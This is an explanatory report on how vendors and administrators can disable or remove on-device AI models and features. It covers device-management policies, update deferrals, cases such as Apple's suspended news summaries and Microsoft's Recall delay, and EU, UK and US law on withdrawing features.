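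If the model dropped the word "not" from summaries, the Mail key would solve only part of the problem. In its list of the older, equivalent restrictions, Apple notes that blocking Mail summaries stops people from requesting them but doesn't affect those the device generates automatically. Employees might therefore keep reading faulty summaries after the administrator had blocked the feature.

macOS 15 had no single key for turning off all Apple Intelligence features, according to tonyyo11's *Apple Intelligence Management in macOS 15 Sequoia*. The main Apple Intelligence switch also stayed visible, so someone could turn it on and believe that the features were available when the employer had blocked them. In Apple Developer Forums' *Apple Intelligence Management*, an Apple product manager wrote that organisations couldn't allow only on-device features, but could turn off individual features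 that might use the cloud.

These settings work only on supervised devices, which are normally owned by the organisation and enrolled during setup. They usually don't work on a teacher's own iPad, even if it has a school email account. Under a US defence checklist for iOS 26, published by STIG A View, any iPhone that can run Apple Intelligence but isn't supervised automatically fails.

According to Apple's *WWDC26 device management updates*, an iPhone running iOS 27 no longer recovers its old management settings when it is restored from a backup. If the organisation has registered the phone with Apple, the phone enrols in management again and gets the current settings.

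### Windows

Microsoft offers many policies for AI features, but most don't affect the models themselves. The table shows the main policies from Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI*.

| Policy | Effect | Deletes or disables? |
|---|---|---|
| AllowRecallEnablement, set to 0 | Removes Recall and its saved snapshots after a restart | Deletes the feature and the user's snapshots |
| DisableAIDataAnalysis | Stops Recall from saving snapshots and removes existing ones | Disables saving and deletes the snapshots |
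| DisableClickToDo | Blocks a tool that analyses a screenshot and suggests actions | Disables |
| DisableCocreator, DisableGenerativeFill, DisableImageCreator | Block three picture tools in Paint | Disables |
| DisableSettingsAgent | Stops an AI model from suggesting search results in Settings | Disables |
| RemoveMicrosoftCopilotApp | Uninstalls the Copilot app under certain conditions | Deletes the app |

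None of these policies removes Phi Silica. Even AllowRecallEnablement probably leaves models such as Image Search on the disk, because Microsoft delivers them separately from Recall. Windows therefore gives administrators much less ability to remove model weights than Chrome does.

The Copilot policy would be little use in an emergency. Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) explains that the policy uninstalls the Copilot app only if Microsoft 365 Copilot is also present, the user didn't install the app, and nobody has opened it in the last 28 days. The policy therefore leaves the app in place for people who use it, and users whose app is removed can reinstall it.

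Some controls only hide a feature. Notebookcheck reports that administrators can hide Copilot in Edge, but that doing so leaves all its code in place. It found no group policy for the AI tools in the Photos app.

Microsoft doesn't list the Home edition of Windows for any of the policies in the table. A small school with Home laptops would have to remove Recall from each one by hand. Many online guides suggest editing the Windows registry instead, which often works, but Microsoft hasn't documented whether those entries take effect on Home. Pro supports most of the policies. Notebookcheck wrote that removing Copilot by policy required Enterprise or Education, but Microsoft also lists Pro from version 25H2. Microsoft still lists DisableClickToDo and DisableSettingsAgent only for test versions of Windows.

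### Android

Android Enterprise, Google's management system for Android, mainly controls apps and updates. On a phone that the organisation fully manages, an administrator can uninstall an ordinary app, which also deletes any model in the app's private storage.

Gemini Nano is harder to remove because it belongs to AICore, a system app. Android's setApplicationHidden function makes an app unavailable but leaves its files in place. Hiding AICore would presumably stop other apps from using Gemini Nano but leave the weights on the phone. It is unclear whether Google supports this, or which other features would stop working.

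If an employee uses a personal phone for work, Android Enterprise usually keeps the work apps in a separate profile. The employer has little control outside that profile, so it probably couldn't withdraw a model that the whole phone shares. It could still manage a browser inside the profile, such as Edge, whose local model policy has covered Android since version 147.

### How administrators can delay a vendor's withdrawal

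Organisations hold back updates so that they can test them on a few devices first. Each platform sets a maximum.

| Platform | Longest deferral | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 30 days for monthly updates, 365 days for new versions of Windows | Delays models inside cumulative updates, and probably Phi Silica, which needs the latest cumulative update |
| iPhone, iPad and Mac | 90 days | Delays models that arrive with a system release |
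| Android | 30 days, or 90 days during a "freeze period" | Probably none for Gemini Nano, which doesn't need a full system update |

An organisation that runs its own Windows update server can go further and withhold an update until it approves it.

Apple exempts Background Security Improvements from the deferral, but this makes little difference because a device can't install them while it is deferring the latest minor system version. Apple also announced that its older method of deferring updates would stop working in version 27. If an organisation hadn't moved to the newer method by then, its devices would presumably update without the usual delay.

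Administrators can also block Chrome's remote flags with the ChromeVariations policy. Google's *Manage the Chrome variations framework* describes three choices: accept all flags, accept only those critical for security or stability, or accept none. Google advises against accepting none, because it then couldn't deliver urgent fixes quickly. Accepting only critical flags suits organisations that control Chrome versions themselves, but the effect on a faulty model is harder to predict. Google might not classify bad summaries as a security or stability problem, and then its instruction to turn them off wouldn't reach those browsers.

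A Known Issue Rollback doesn't need such a block, because it doesn't reach managed Windows computers unless the administrator acts. The administrator has to download and apply Microsoft's Group Policy template for the rollback, or ask Microsoft support for one if there isn't a suitable template. Different versions of Windows often need different templates. The administrator has to set the policy to "Disabled" to turn off the faulty new code, and choosing "Enabled" in the belief that this turns on the rollback would leave the fault in place. Each computer then has to pick up the new setting and restart.

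### Three laptops with the same faulty summariser

Suppose a Windows update released on day 0 adds a message summariser that drops the word "not". The vendor discovers the fault on day 40 and issues a Known Issue Rollback the same day. It releases a corrected update on day 50.

In this example, the summariser's code supports rollback. Three laptops are online every day, restart every night and install each update as soon as their settings allow. One is a home laptop. The other two belong to a company, which allows updates immediately on one and defers them for 30 days on the other.

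The home laptop receives the rollback automatically within 24 hours, but the two company laptops do not. If the administrator applies the template on day 42, the summariser stops on both that day. Otherwise, each has to wait for the corrected update.

| Laptop | Faulty summaries begin | They stop if the administrator applies the rollback | They stop if the administrator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
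| Home | Day 0 | Not applicable | By day 41 |
| Company, normal updates | Day 0 | Day 42 | Day 50 |
| Company, 30-day deferral | Day 30 | Day 42 | Day 80 |

If the administrator does nothing, both company laptops produce faulty summaries for 50 days, because the deferral delays the fault and the correction equally. With a prompt rollback, the deferred laptop produces faulty summaries for only 12 days, compared with about 41 on the home laptop. The deferred laptop would have produced none if the vendor had found the fault by day 29 and stopped offering the update.

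The longer Apple deferral can cause a Mac to install a faulty version after the corrected one is already out. If the summariser came with a macOS release on the same dates, a Mac with a 90-day deferral would install the faulty version on day 90, 40 days after the corrected one came out, and keep it until day 140. Apple typically leaves updates available for up to 180 days so that devices on the maximum deferral can still get them, although it could presumably withdraw a release it knew was faulty.

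An administrator can order an organisation's Macs to install a particular release by a set date and time, and that order overrides any deferral of that release. At the deadline, each Mac closes every open app, even if there are unsaved documents, and restarts if necessary. A Mac that is offline at the deadline tries again when it next connects.

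## What vendors have done when on-device AI features failed

The best-documented cases of an AI feature going wrong or disappearing from people's devices are Apple's news notification summaries, Microsoft's Recall, Google's Daily Hub and Microsoft's Copilot app. None involved the urgent withdrawal of a dangerous model. Four cases are too few to show what vendors usually do, and these four differ greatly. Microsoft postponed Recall before its general release, Daily Hub relied at least partly on the cloud, and Microsoft removed Copilot, a cloud assistant, by mistake. Only Apple switched off a feature on people's devices because a local model had apparently written false summaries.

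People objected to how Chrome's 4 GB model was delivered, not to anything it had done, so that dispute isn't an example of a failed on-device AI feature.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple Intelligence can condense several notifications from one app into a single line. In late 2024, the feature worked on iPhone 16 models, the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, and some iPads and Macs. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) believed that Apple's 3-billion-parameter model generated the summaries on the device, and Apple later described a local model of that size.

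On 21 November 2024, Apple's notification summary feature combined three New York Times headlines and produced the summary "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A ProPublica journalist pointed out the mistake on social media. Three weeks later, a summary under the BBC's name falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The other two items in the notification were accurate.

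By 14 December the BBC had complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly. Users could report a bad summary from their own devices, but Apple didn't disclose how many had done so.

When Apple replied to the BBC in January, it first planned to keep the feature and label it better. Computing's *Apple shelves misleading AI news alert feature* quotes Apple's promise of an update "in the coming weeks" that would make clear when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Press groups said this wasn't enough, and a Washington Post technology columnist then reported another false summary, of his own newspaper's reporting. By 16 January Apple had decided to suspend the summaries for news and entertainment apps, which the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called a rare U-turn.

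Apple first gave the change to testers in a beta version of iOS 18.3. It released the finished version to everyone on 27 January, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025).

The update disabled summaries for every app in the App Store's news and entertainment category. According to iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta*, this included YouTube, Disney+, Apple Music and GarageBand, a music-recording app. People still received these apps' ordinary notifications. Other apps kept their summaries, now in italics, so iOS 18.3 must have left a working summarisation model on the phone, although Apple may have changed its weights in the same update.

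Apple made the change through a system update and gave no sign of having used a remote flag. Someone who stayed on iOS 18.2 could therefore still receive false headlines after Apple had publicly suspended the feature, unless they turned summaries off themselves. It isn't clear whether Apple had a faster method. Apple later fixed the iPhone 17 download fault without a system update, which shows that it can change some parts of Apple Intelligence from its servers.

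Apple also didn't treat the problem as an emergency. It suspended the news summaries in iOS 18.3, which was already in testing. MacRumors' *Here Are Apple's Full Release Notes for iOS 18.3* (2025) lists the suspension alongside a calendar feature and a calculator fix. According to the notes, the summaries are "temporarily unavailable" and users who opt in will see them again.

### How the summaries came back

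Apple brought back notification summaries for news apps in a trial version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). The BBC had asked Apple not to. Most people got the summaries back with the public release of iOS 26 on 15 September, 231 days after iOS 18.3 switched them off.

When Apple re-enabled notification summaries for news apps in iOS 26 beta 4, it let people choose whether to have summaries in each of three categories: news and entertainment, communication and social media, and everything else. Anyone who chose the first saw a red warning that read, "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information" (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). Apple also labeled the summaries as written by Apple Intelligence.

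Apple said it had improved the summaries but gave few details. iOS 26 came with a new version of Apple's on-device model, so the feature probably came back with different weights. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* also concluded that Apple had improved the model. Its writer had seen about one inaccurate summary a week in iOS 18 but couldn't remember any since the feature returned. He had found no reports of new controversies, even though more people now owned a suitable device.

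That is one person's experience, and early testers had found new oddities. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* describes a summary that covered five news items and began "Cannabis smells everywhere". heise online argued that better weights could help only to a limited extent, because the model was still shortening text that was already very short. The full article would provide more context, but the phone would have to get it from the app or open the link, and Apple had no plans for either.

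If that diagnosis is right, Apple couldn't have fixed the fault just by sending out a corrected model in January. Switching off one use of the model made more sense, because the same weights might perform well on a long email and badly on a ten-word headline.

### Recall before its release

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes snapshots of the screen and uses local AI to make them searchable, so someone can find a recipe they saw last week without remembering the website. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), all the processing takes place on the computer, and Recall doesn't need the cloud to store or analyse the snapshots.

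Microsoft's announcement of Recall drew immediate criticism over privacy and security. On 7 June the company announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. It also encrypted the search index and required users to prove they were present, using the Windows Hello sign-in system, before viewing their snapshots. The changes suggest that the main concern was another person or program on the same computer reading the record, which local processing does not prevent.

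On 13 June, 24 days after announcing Recall, Microsoft postponed its release. It had planned to offer a preview on all Copilot+ PCs from 18 June, but now expected to release it within weeks to members of the Windows Insider Program, who test unfinished versions of Windows, before offering it more widely. In a later update to the same post, Microsoft (2024) moved the testers' version to October.

Microsoft therefore had no released feature to switch off for ordinary buyers and no snapshots of theirs to delete. Some early software was already in circulation, though. TechSpot (2024) reported that Microsoft had paused a preview of Windows 11 24H2 and that people believed the changes to Recall were the reason.

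Recall was dangerous because of what it would store, not because its model had given wrong answers. Deleting the weights after release would have left every saved snapshot on the disk, so a vendor withdrawing a feature like this would also have to delete its records, as Microsoft's current policy for administrators does. Microsoft later released Recall on Copilot+ PCs.

### Daily Hub on the Pixel 10

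Google introduced Daily Hub with the Pixel 10 phones in August 2025. It was supposed to summarize people's day, with the weather, calendar events, reminders and suggestions for things to watch or read.

The Pixel 10's Daily Hub worked badly from the start. It gave only the current temperature, with no forecast, and its calendar listed only events that were about to begin. Google's Gemini models suggested topics for it, including "Perfect belly dance finger cymbals". Daily Hub often didn't appear where people were supposed to find it, according to Android Central's *Pixel 10's Daily Hub is gone for now*.

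Google paused Daily Hub on the Pixel 10 by 8 September 2025. This was less than two weeks after the phones went on sale, according to Tech Edition's *Google pauses Pixel 10 Daily Hub to improve performance* (2025). Google had labelled the feature a "public preview", which gave it some leeway to pause it. In a statement in Android Authority's *Google quietly hits pause on a brand-new Pixel 10 feature* (2025), Google called the pause temporary and said it was working on the feature's performance and personalisation.

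Daily Hub relied at least partly on the cloud, since a phone can't produce current weather or new YouTube videos by itself. Google didn't disclose whether Gemini Nano wrote any of the text, how it paused the feature, or whether phones deleted any files. Because Daily Hub appeared inside Google's own news feed, Google may have been able to remove it with a remote flag. Google had little reason to remove Gemini Nano, because other apps on the same phones also used it.

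Daily Hub still hadn't returned in May 2026. On 19 May Google announced Daily Brief, a similar morning summary in its Gemini app for subscribers to its paid AI plans. Android Authority thought Daily Hub would probably never come back (*One of Gemini's newest features is already ruined*, 2026). Google had evidently revived the idea as Daily Brief, which probably relies mainly on cloud models. If so, Google can correct it on its own servers, without waiting for phones to update.

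### The accidental removal of Copilot

Microsoft's monthly Windows security updates of 11 March 2025 uninstalled the Copilot app on some computers and removed its icon from the taskbar. Windows Latest's *Copilot app for Windows 11* (2025) cites reports from people with Windows 10 and two versions of Windows 11, each of which had its own update.

Windows Latest first reported the problem on 15 March. In a short notice on its support pages, Microsoft admitted that Windows had "unintentionally uninstalled" the Copilot app and told people they could reinstall it from the Microsoft Store. Microsoft had sent out a fix by 20 March, according to Windows Latest's *Copilot app for Windows 11 fixed* (2025). Microsoft's *March 11, 2025—KB5053598 (OS Build 26100.3476)* (2025) says affected devices "are being returned to their original state", but doesn't say how many there were.

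This incident shows that a routine Windows update can delete an AI app from many computers without their owners asking. It didn't remove a local model, because Copilot's main models run on Microsoft's servers. According to the same support page, Windows updates don't update Store apps. A Windows update could therefore remove an app that it wouldn't normally supply.

The mistake makes it more plausible that Microsoft could deliberately remove Image Creation through an update. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft could do the same to Phi Silica, which users can't remove from a Copilot+ PC.

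Microsoft also had to decide which computers to repair. Some people had presumably uninstalled Copilot on purpose before March, and reinstalling it on every computer that lacked it would have reversed their decision. A vendor that deleted a model by mistake would face the same problem, and the size of the file would make it worse.

### The cases side by side

| | Apple's news summaries | Recall | Daily Hub | Copilot app |
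|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public complaint | 21 November 2024 | Between 20 May and 7 June 2024 | Soon after the August 2025 launch | By 15 March 2025 |
| Company's decision | By 16 January 2025 | 13 June 2024 | By 8 September 2025 | None, the removal was a mistake |
| Release of the change | 27 January 2025 | None needed for the public | Around 8 September 2025 | Removal on 11 March 2025, correction by 20 March |
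| Where the AI ran | On the device, as far as is known | On the device | At least partly in the cloud | In the cloud |
| Change on the device | No summaries for news and entertainment apps | None for ordinary buyers | Daily Hub disappeared | Windows uninstalled the app |
| Weights removed? | No | No evidence of it | Unknown, but unlikely | No local model involved |
| Return | 15 September 2025, with warnings | Later released, off by default | Not by May 2026 | Microsoft began restoring it within days |

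### Do vendors leave the model in place?

When on-device AI features failed, Apple left the underlying model on users' devices, and Google probably did too. Both companies had a practical reason, because other features used the same model. If Apple had deleted its language model to stop false headlines, it would also have broken writing tools and email summaries for people who had no complaint about them.

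Recall hadn't been released and Copilot used the cloud, so they provide almost no evidence here. The claim that vendors usually disable a feature and keep the model therefore depends on one clear case and one probable case. Gemini Nano disappeared from the developer Li's copy of Chrome in 2026, which is a possible exception, but if Google caused this, it did so by accident.

Apple suspended summaries only for the categories that contained news, although there were also reports in 2024 that its summaries of emails and text messages were sometimes wrong. News organisations had their names and logos beside the errors and could complain in public. A person whose summary of a pharmacist's message left out the word "not" might never discover the error, and would lack a news organisation's means of publicising it. The pause therefore covered the errors that had caused the most public trouble, which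 were not necessarily the ones that could do the most harm.

### Was the decision slower than the delivery?

The Apple case has enough dates for a rough answer. There is no adoption figure for iOS 18.3 itself, so the time it took to reach half of iPhones is estimated from how quickly other small iOS updates spread.

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the first reported error to the BBC's complaint | About 3 weeks |
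| From the BBC's complaint to Apple's decision | At least 33 days |
| From the decision to the public release of iOS 18.3 | 11 days |
| From the release to half of the iPhones | About 2 to 6 weeks |

Apple took 56 days from the first error to announce a suspension, and another 11 to release the update that made it. Phones don't all install an update on the day it is released, so half of iPhones would have had the change some time between 25 and 53 days after the decision, about as long as Apple took to act on the BBC's complaint. For the last tenth of iPhones, delivery would almost certainly have taken longer than the decision.

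These are the dates of Apple's announcements, and the company may have decided earlier. Apple also spent part of the time on a different remedy, the clearer labels, which it later abandoned.

Google pulled Daily Hub much faster, but nobody outside the company knows how long the pause took to reach every phone. Microsoft appears to have corrected its accidental deletion of the Copilot app within five days of the first press report. It had little to deliberate about because the deletion was unintentional. A company deciding whether its model is dangerous would have to reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is and accept the embarrassment of a withdrawal.

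A dangerous model might force a quicker decision than false headlines did. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file that was crashing computers in 78 minutes, but repairs took days. Delivering the fix is the slow part when a fault is that obvious, but when a model is only occasionally wrong, and plausibly so, most of the delay may come before the company accepts that there is a problem.

### Is it easier to pull a feature before release?

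Withdrawing an on-device AI feature is clearly easier, technically, before release than after. Microsoft changed its plans five days before Recall was due, when no public copies had been installed. Apple had to send an update to every affected device and wait for people to install it. If Microsoft had acted after Recall's release, it would also have had to deal with the snapshots the feature had taken.

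The commercial effects of withdrawing a feature are less clear. Microsoft promoted Recall as a reason to buy a new kind of computer, then had to launch those computers without it. Google dropped Daily Hub, a minor preview feature, within two weeks of the phones going on sale, and the press mostly approved. The harm to a company seems to depend at least as much on how heavily it has promoted a feature as on whether people already have it.

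Postponing a release also works only for faults that people can find before the release. Critics could object to Recall based on Microsoft's description alone, because the risk came from storing pictures of everything on the screen. They couldn't have predicted from Apple's description that its summariser would report an arrest warrant as an arrest. That error came to light once the feature was summarising real headlines on people's phones, and by then Apple needed an update to stop it.

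## What the law allows and requires when a model is withdrawn

Apple apparently did not need permission to switch off its news summaries, even though it had used Apple Intelligence to sell phones. Consumer law rarely stops a company from removing a feature, but it can require the company to give notice, compensate customers or release them from their contracts. Other laws, including the EU's AI Act, can require a company to withdraw a faulty model.

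### Changing digital content in the EU

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) sets out when a trader may change digital content, such as an app, that it supplies over a period of time. (A directive is an EU law that each member country puts into its own legislation.) The article covers changes that go beyond keeping the content "in conformity", which means matching the contract and what a customer can reasonably expect. The trader may make such a change if it meets these conditions:

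- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
- The trader explains the change clearly.
- If the change would do more than minor harm to the consumer's use of the content, the trader gives reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice has to cover what will change, when, and the right to end the contract.

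Replacing a faulty model with a corrected one would usually keep an app in conformity, so Article 19 wouldn't restrict it. Removing the feature altogether is a bigger change. The directive's recitals (its introductory paragraphs) include examples of valid reasons, such as a new technical environment or "other important operational reasons". Safety isn't among the examples, but a court would probably accept it if the contract mentioned it.

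When a change does more than minor harm, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. If a developer emails its customers on 1 March and removes a summariser on 15 March, the customers have until 14 April to end their contracts. Someone who had paid for a year in advance would get a refund for the remaining months.

The consumer loses this right if the trader lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms to the contract. This exception is useful when a company redesigns an app, but a company withdrawing a dangerous model can't leave it available.

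Article 19 has no explicit exception for emergencies. A developer that discovers its model drops the word "not" from medical warnings will want to switch it off the same day. A court might accept a few hours' notice as reasonable. Even if it didn't, the customer would be entitled to a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. The developer would therefore risk having to pay compensation, but it wouldn't have to leave the model running.

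The directive also covers software that people get by providing personal data instead of money, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the product or to obey the law. It may therefore cover Chrome for someone who signs in and lets Google use their data for advertising. The directive normally excludes free and open-source software, and so probably excludes many local model apps.

### A model sold as part of a phone

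Under Article 3(4), Directive 2019/770 doesn't apply to digital content that comes with a phone if the phone can't perform its functions without the content and the contract for the phone requires the seller to provide it. Such content comes under the European Union's Sale of Goods Directive, 2019/771, which has no equivalent of Article 19 of Directive 2019/770.

An advertised summariser should pass the contract test. According to the recitals, if a smart TV is advertised as including a certain video app, the app is part of the sale, even if the buyer has to download it. In case of doubt, the law presumes that the sale includes the content. A game that someone later downloads from an app store falls under a separate contract.

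The function test is harder to apply. A phone without a summariser can still make calls, take photos and open messages. German law (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2021) refers to goods that can't perform "their functions" without the digital product, but doesn't specify whether this means all their functions. Artz (2023) reports in *Viel Neues im BGB* that German lawyers disagree about whether only basic functions count.

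Another approach is to treat the operating system, which the phone can't work without, as a single digital product that includes the summariser. Riehm (2021), in *BGB-Update 2021*, lists smartphones among the standard examples of goods with digital elements, and applies sales law to the whole contract even when another company supplies the software, as Google does for Samsung phones. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that sales law covers a built-in summariser.

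| | Digital content rules (2019/770) | Sale of goods rules (2019/771) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible to the buyer? | The trader that supplies the content | The shop that sold the phone |
| Is there a procedure for removing a feature? | Yes, in Article 19 | No |
| What can the buyer get after a removal? | An end to the contract within 30 days, if the harm is more than minor | Repair or replacement, then a price reduction or sometimes a refund |

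Under the sales rules, goods must have the features a buyer can reasonably expect, taking into account the manufacturer's public statements, "particularly in advertising or on labelling". If an update removes such a feature from a phone, the seller has to bring the phone back into conformity. Artz explains that a phone that was flawless when bought can therefore become defective after delivery.

A shop could avoid this only if the buyer had expressly and separately accepted, at the time of purchase, that the summariser might disappear. A clause in a long licence agreement wouldn't be enough.

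The seller's responsibility lasts at least two years, and longer if the contract promises a digital service for longer. In Germany, according to Artz, claims about missing or harmful updates don't expire until at least 12 months after the buyer's entitlement to updates ends. The German rules apply to purchases made since 1 January 2022, according to Handelsverband Bayern (2024), a retailers' association.

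### Hiding what an update does

Since 27 September 2026, EU countries have had to ban traders from hiding that a software update will make a product work worse. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) adds this to a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to prove that the omission misled anyone. The ban covers security updates too. One recital gives the example of a phone update that harms the battery or slows certain apps.

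The same directive bans traders from presenting an update as necessary when it only improves features. A vendor couldn't call a new model necessary if its only improvement was livelier summaries.

The directive allows a company to remove a feature as long as it doesn't hide the negative effects from consumers. During the negotiations, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents technology companies, pointed out that some updates protect people, such as battery software that prevents fires, and agreed that consumers should be told about any negative effect on durability. Similarly, a vendor can immediately send an update that removes a dangerous summariser, but would break the rule if the update notes mentioned only "performance improvements".

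It is less clear whether the rule covers remote flags. The directive defines a software update as an update that keeps a product in conformity or changes its functionality. A flag installs no new software, but the user still loses the feature. A cautious vendor would tell users about flags too.

Authorities could already punish companies under older rules for not telling users about an update's effects. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay a €25 million fine in France for failing to tell iPhone owners that updates could slow down their phones.

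### The United Kingdom

Section 40 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 covers digital content that the trader or another company has a right to modify. After a modification, the content must still be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The trader can improve or add features, provided the content still matches the original description.

If a shop described a phone as able to summarise messages, an update that removed the summariser would therefore probably put the shop in breach. Unlike Article 19, section 40 doesn't let the trader avoid this by giving notice and allowing the buyer to end the contract. Under section 16, a phone doesn't conform to its contract if its digital content doesn't, so the buyer can ask for a repair or replacement. If that fails, the buyer can ask for a price reduction or return the phone.

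These rights mainly protect people who have paid. They also cover free content that comes with a paid product, but only if people generally can't get that content without paying for something. Anyone can download Chrome for free, so its users would struggle to rely on section 40 if Google removed Gemini Nano.

### Deception, contracts and computer access in the United States

The US has no general federal law on removing features after a sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws that often let customers sue.

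In 2016 the FTC examined a plan by Nest, a sister company of Google, to shut down Revolv hubs, which controlled lights and other equipment in people's homes. The FTC took no action, partly because few people owned a hub and Nest was offering refunds, but it warned that making a customer's device useless could be an unfair practice. The case against withdrawing an AI model from a phone is much weaker, because the phone loses only one of many features.

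Sony's PlayStation 3 is a closer comparison. It originally let owners install another operating system, such as Linux. In April 2010 Sony removed this option through an update, citing security. Owners who refused the update lost access to online games. A trial judge dismissed their lawsuit, but an appeals court revived some of the advertising claims in 2014. Sony settled in 2018, so no court finally decided whether a genuine security reason would have excused the removal.

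A customer might also accuse the vendor of unauthorised access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. It defines damage to include making data or a program unavailable, so deleting a model could qualify. Such a claim is difficult because vendors normally get authorisation through their licences, and many customers also approve the update themselves.

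A vendor would have much weaker authorisation to delete a file it hadn't supplied. If Google used Chrome to search a laptop for copies of an open-weight model and delete them, a licence to update Chrome wouldn't obviously cover deleting the owner's other files. The law may therefore protect some copies that a withdrawal already can't reach for technical reasons.

In 2009, Amazon remotely deleted two George Orwell books from customers' Kindle e-readers because the publisher hadn't had the right to sell them. Amazon gave refunds, but a student sued after losing the text that their notes referred to. In the settlement, Amazon promised not to delete books from US customers' Kindles except in certain circumstances, such as a court order or a need to protect the device from harmful code. A dangerous language model might not count as harmful code, since that term usually means something like a virus.

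### The Siri settlement

The largest case about Apple Intelligence advertising concerns features that arrived late. In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that could find a mother's flight details in a user's emails and messages. It advertised these abilities with the iPhone 16, then postponed them in March 2025.

Peter Landsheft filed the first proposed class action that month, and seven related cases followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The plaintiffs alleged false advertising and unfair competition under California law (The Next Web). They argued that buyers would have paid less for the phone, or not bought it, if they had known the features were missing (Quartz, 2026).

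Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers people in the US who bought an iPhone 15 Pro or any iPhone 16 model between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. A judge gave preliminary approval on 17 July, according to MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026). Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim (AppleInsider, *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features*, 2026). The hearing on final approval is on 24 February 2027 (Finance.ua, *Apple може виплатити власникам iPhone по $95 через затримку Siri AI*, 2026).

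The basic payment is $25 per phone, rising to as much as $95 if few people claim. In November the lawyers expected at least $61, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). At that rate, the $250 million fund would cover about 4.1 million phones, or 11 per cent of the roughly 36 million buyers The Next Web reports. The actual share must be lower, because legal fees and costs also come out of the fund.

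The settlement shows that advertising an AI feature that isn't available can be expensive. It sets no legal precedent, and it doesn't establish that a company has to pay when it removes a feature that worked. Apple's buyers did not have the new Siri during the period in dispute, whereas people who lost the news summaries had already used them.

Apple also faces a shareholder's lawsuit over the same features. The suit, from June 2025, alleges that Apple's statements about Siri harmed investors when its share price fell, according to MacTech's *Apple’s class action lawsuit over the delayed ‘more personalized’ Siri* (2026). A company that heavily promotes an on-device model and then withdraws it could face both kinds of lawsuit.

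### What the vendors' licences allow

The three main vendors all have terms that support removing features:

- Google's general terms of May 2024 allow it to add or remove features. Google promises reasonable notice of changes that harm users, except in urgent situations such as security problems.
- Apple's licence for iOS 18 warns that updates may not include every existing feature. Apple also reserves the right to disable its services without notice.
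- Under Microsoft's licence for Windows 11, users agree to receive automatic updates without further notice. A separate agreement for Microsoft's online services lets it remove features from them.

These terms are most useful to vendors in the US, where they help show that the customer authorised the change. In the EU, under Article 22 of Directive 2019/770, a term that weakens the consumer's basic rights in advance doesn't bind the consumer. German law also rejects standard terms that let a company change what it promised, unless the change is reasonable for the customer. UK law treats a term that lets a company change a product's characteristics without a valid reason as potentially unfair.

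A vendor that wants to be able to withdraw a model quickly would do better with a specific contract term. The term could allow the company to disable an AI feature that creates a risk of injury, and explain how the company will tell users. This would help meet Article 19's requirement for a valid reason, although a phone buyer might still have a claim against the shop.

### Recall and withdrawal under the AI Act

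The AI Act distinguishes between *withdrawal*, which prevents an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and *recall*, which applies to systems that have already reached the organisations using them. Stopping new downloads would be a withdrawal. Under Article 3, a recall can mean returning the system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider could therefore recall a system by disabling it with a remote flag, even if every copy of the weights stayed on disk.

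The definition of recall refers to systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, it covers an employer's laptops but not someone's own phone. Authorities might still act on private phones, because the EU's general rules on market surveillance also apply to AI systems, and their definition of recall refers to end users.

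Three articles give the main duties and powers:

| Article | Who acts | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| 79 | A national market surveillance authority | The authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the Act's rules | Since 2 August 2026 |
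| 93 | The European Commission | The Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model | Since 2 August 2026 |

The EU originally planned to apply most of its rules for high-risk AI from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before that date. The later of the two new deadlines is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

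Article 20 wouldn't cover an ordinary message summariser even without the delay, because the summariser isn't high-risk. High-risk systems include AI for recruitment, exam marking and credit decisions. A summariser that a phone maker sold specifically for interpreting medical instructions could come under medical device rules and then count as high-risk.

Article 79 covers a wider range of AI systems, but an authority has to find both a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and a breach of the Act. It can then give the company up to 15 working days to act. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict or recall the system. While most high-risk rules are on hold, the main breaches an authority can find are of the transparency rules and the bans on certain uses, such as harmful manipulation. Producing bad summaries does not by itself break either set of rules. If the same company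 developed both the model and the feature, as Apple did with its summaries, the Commission's AI Office also has the powers of a market surveillance authority.

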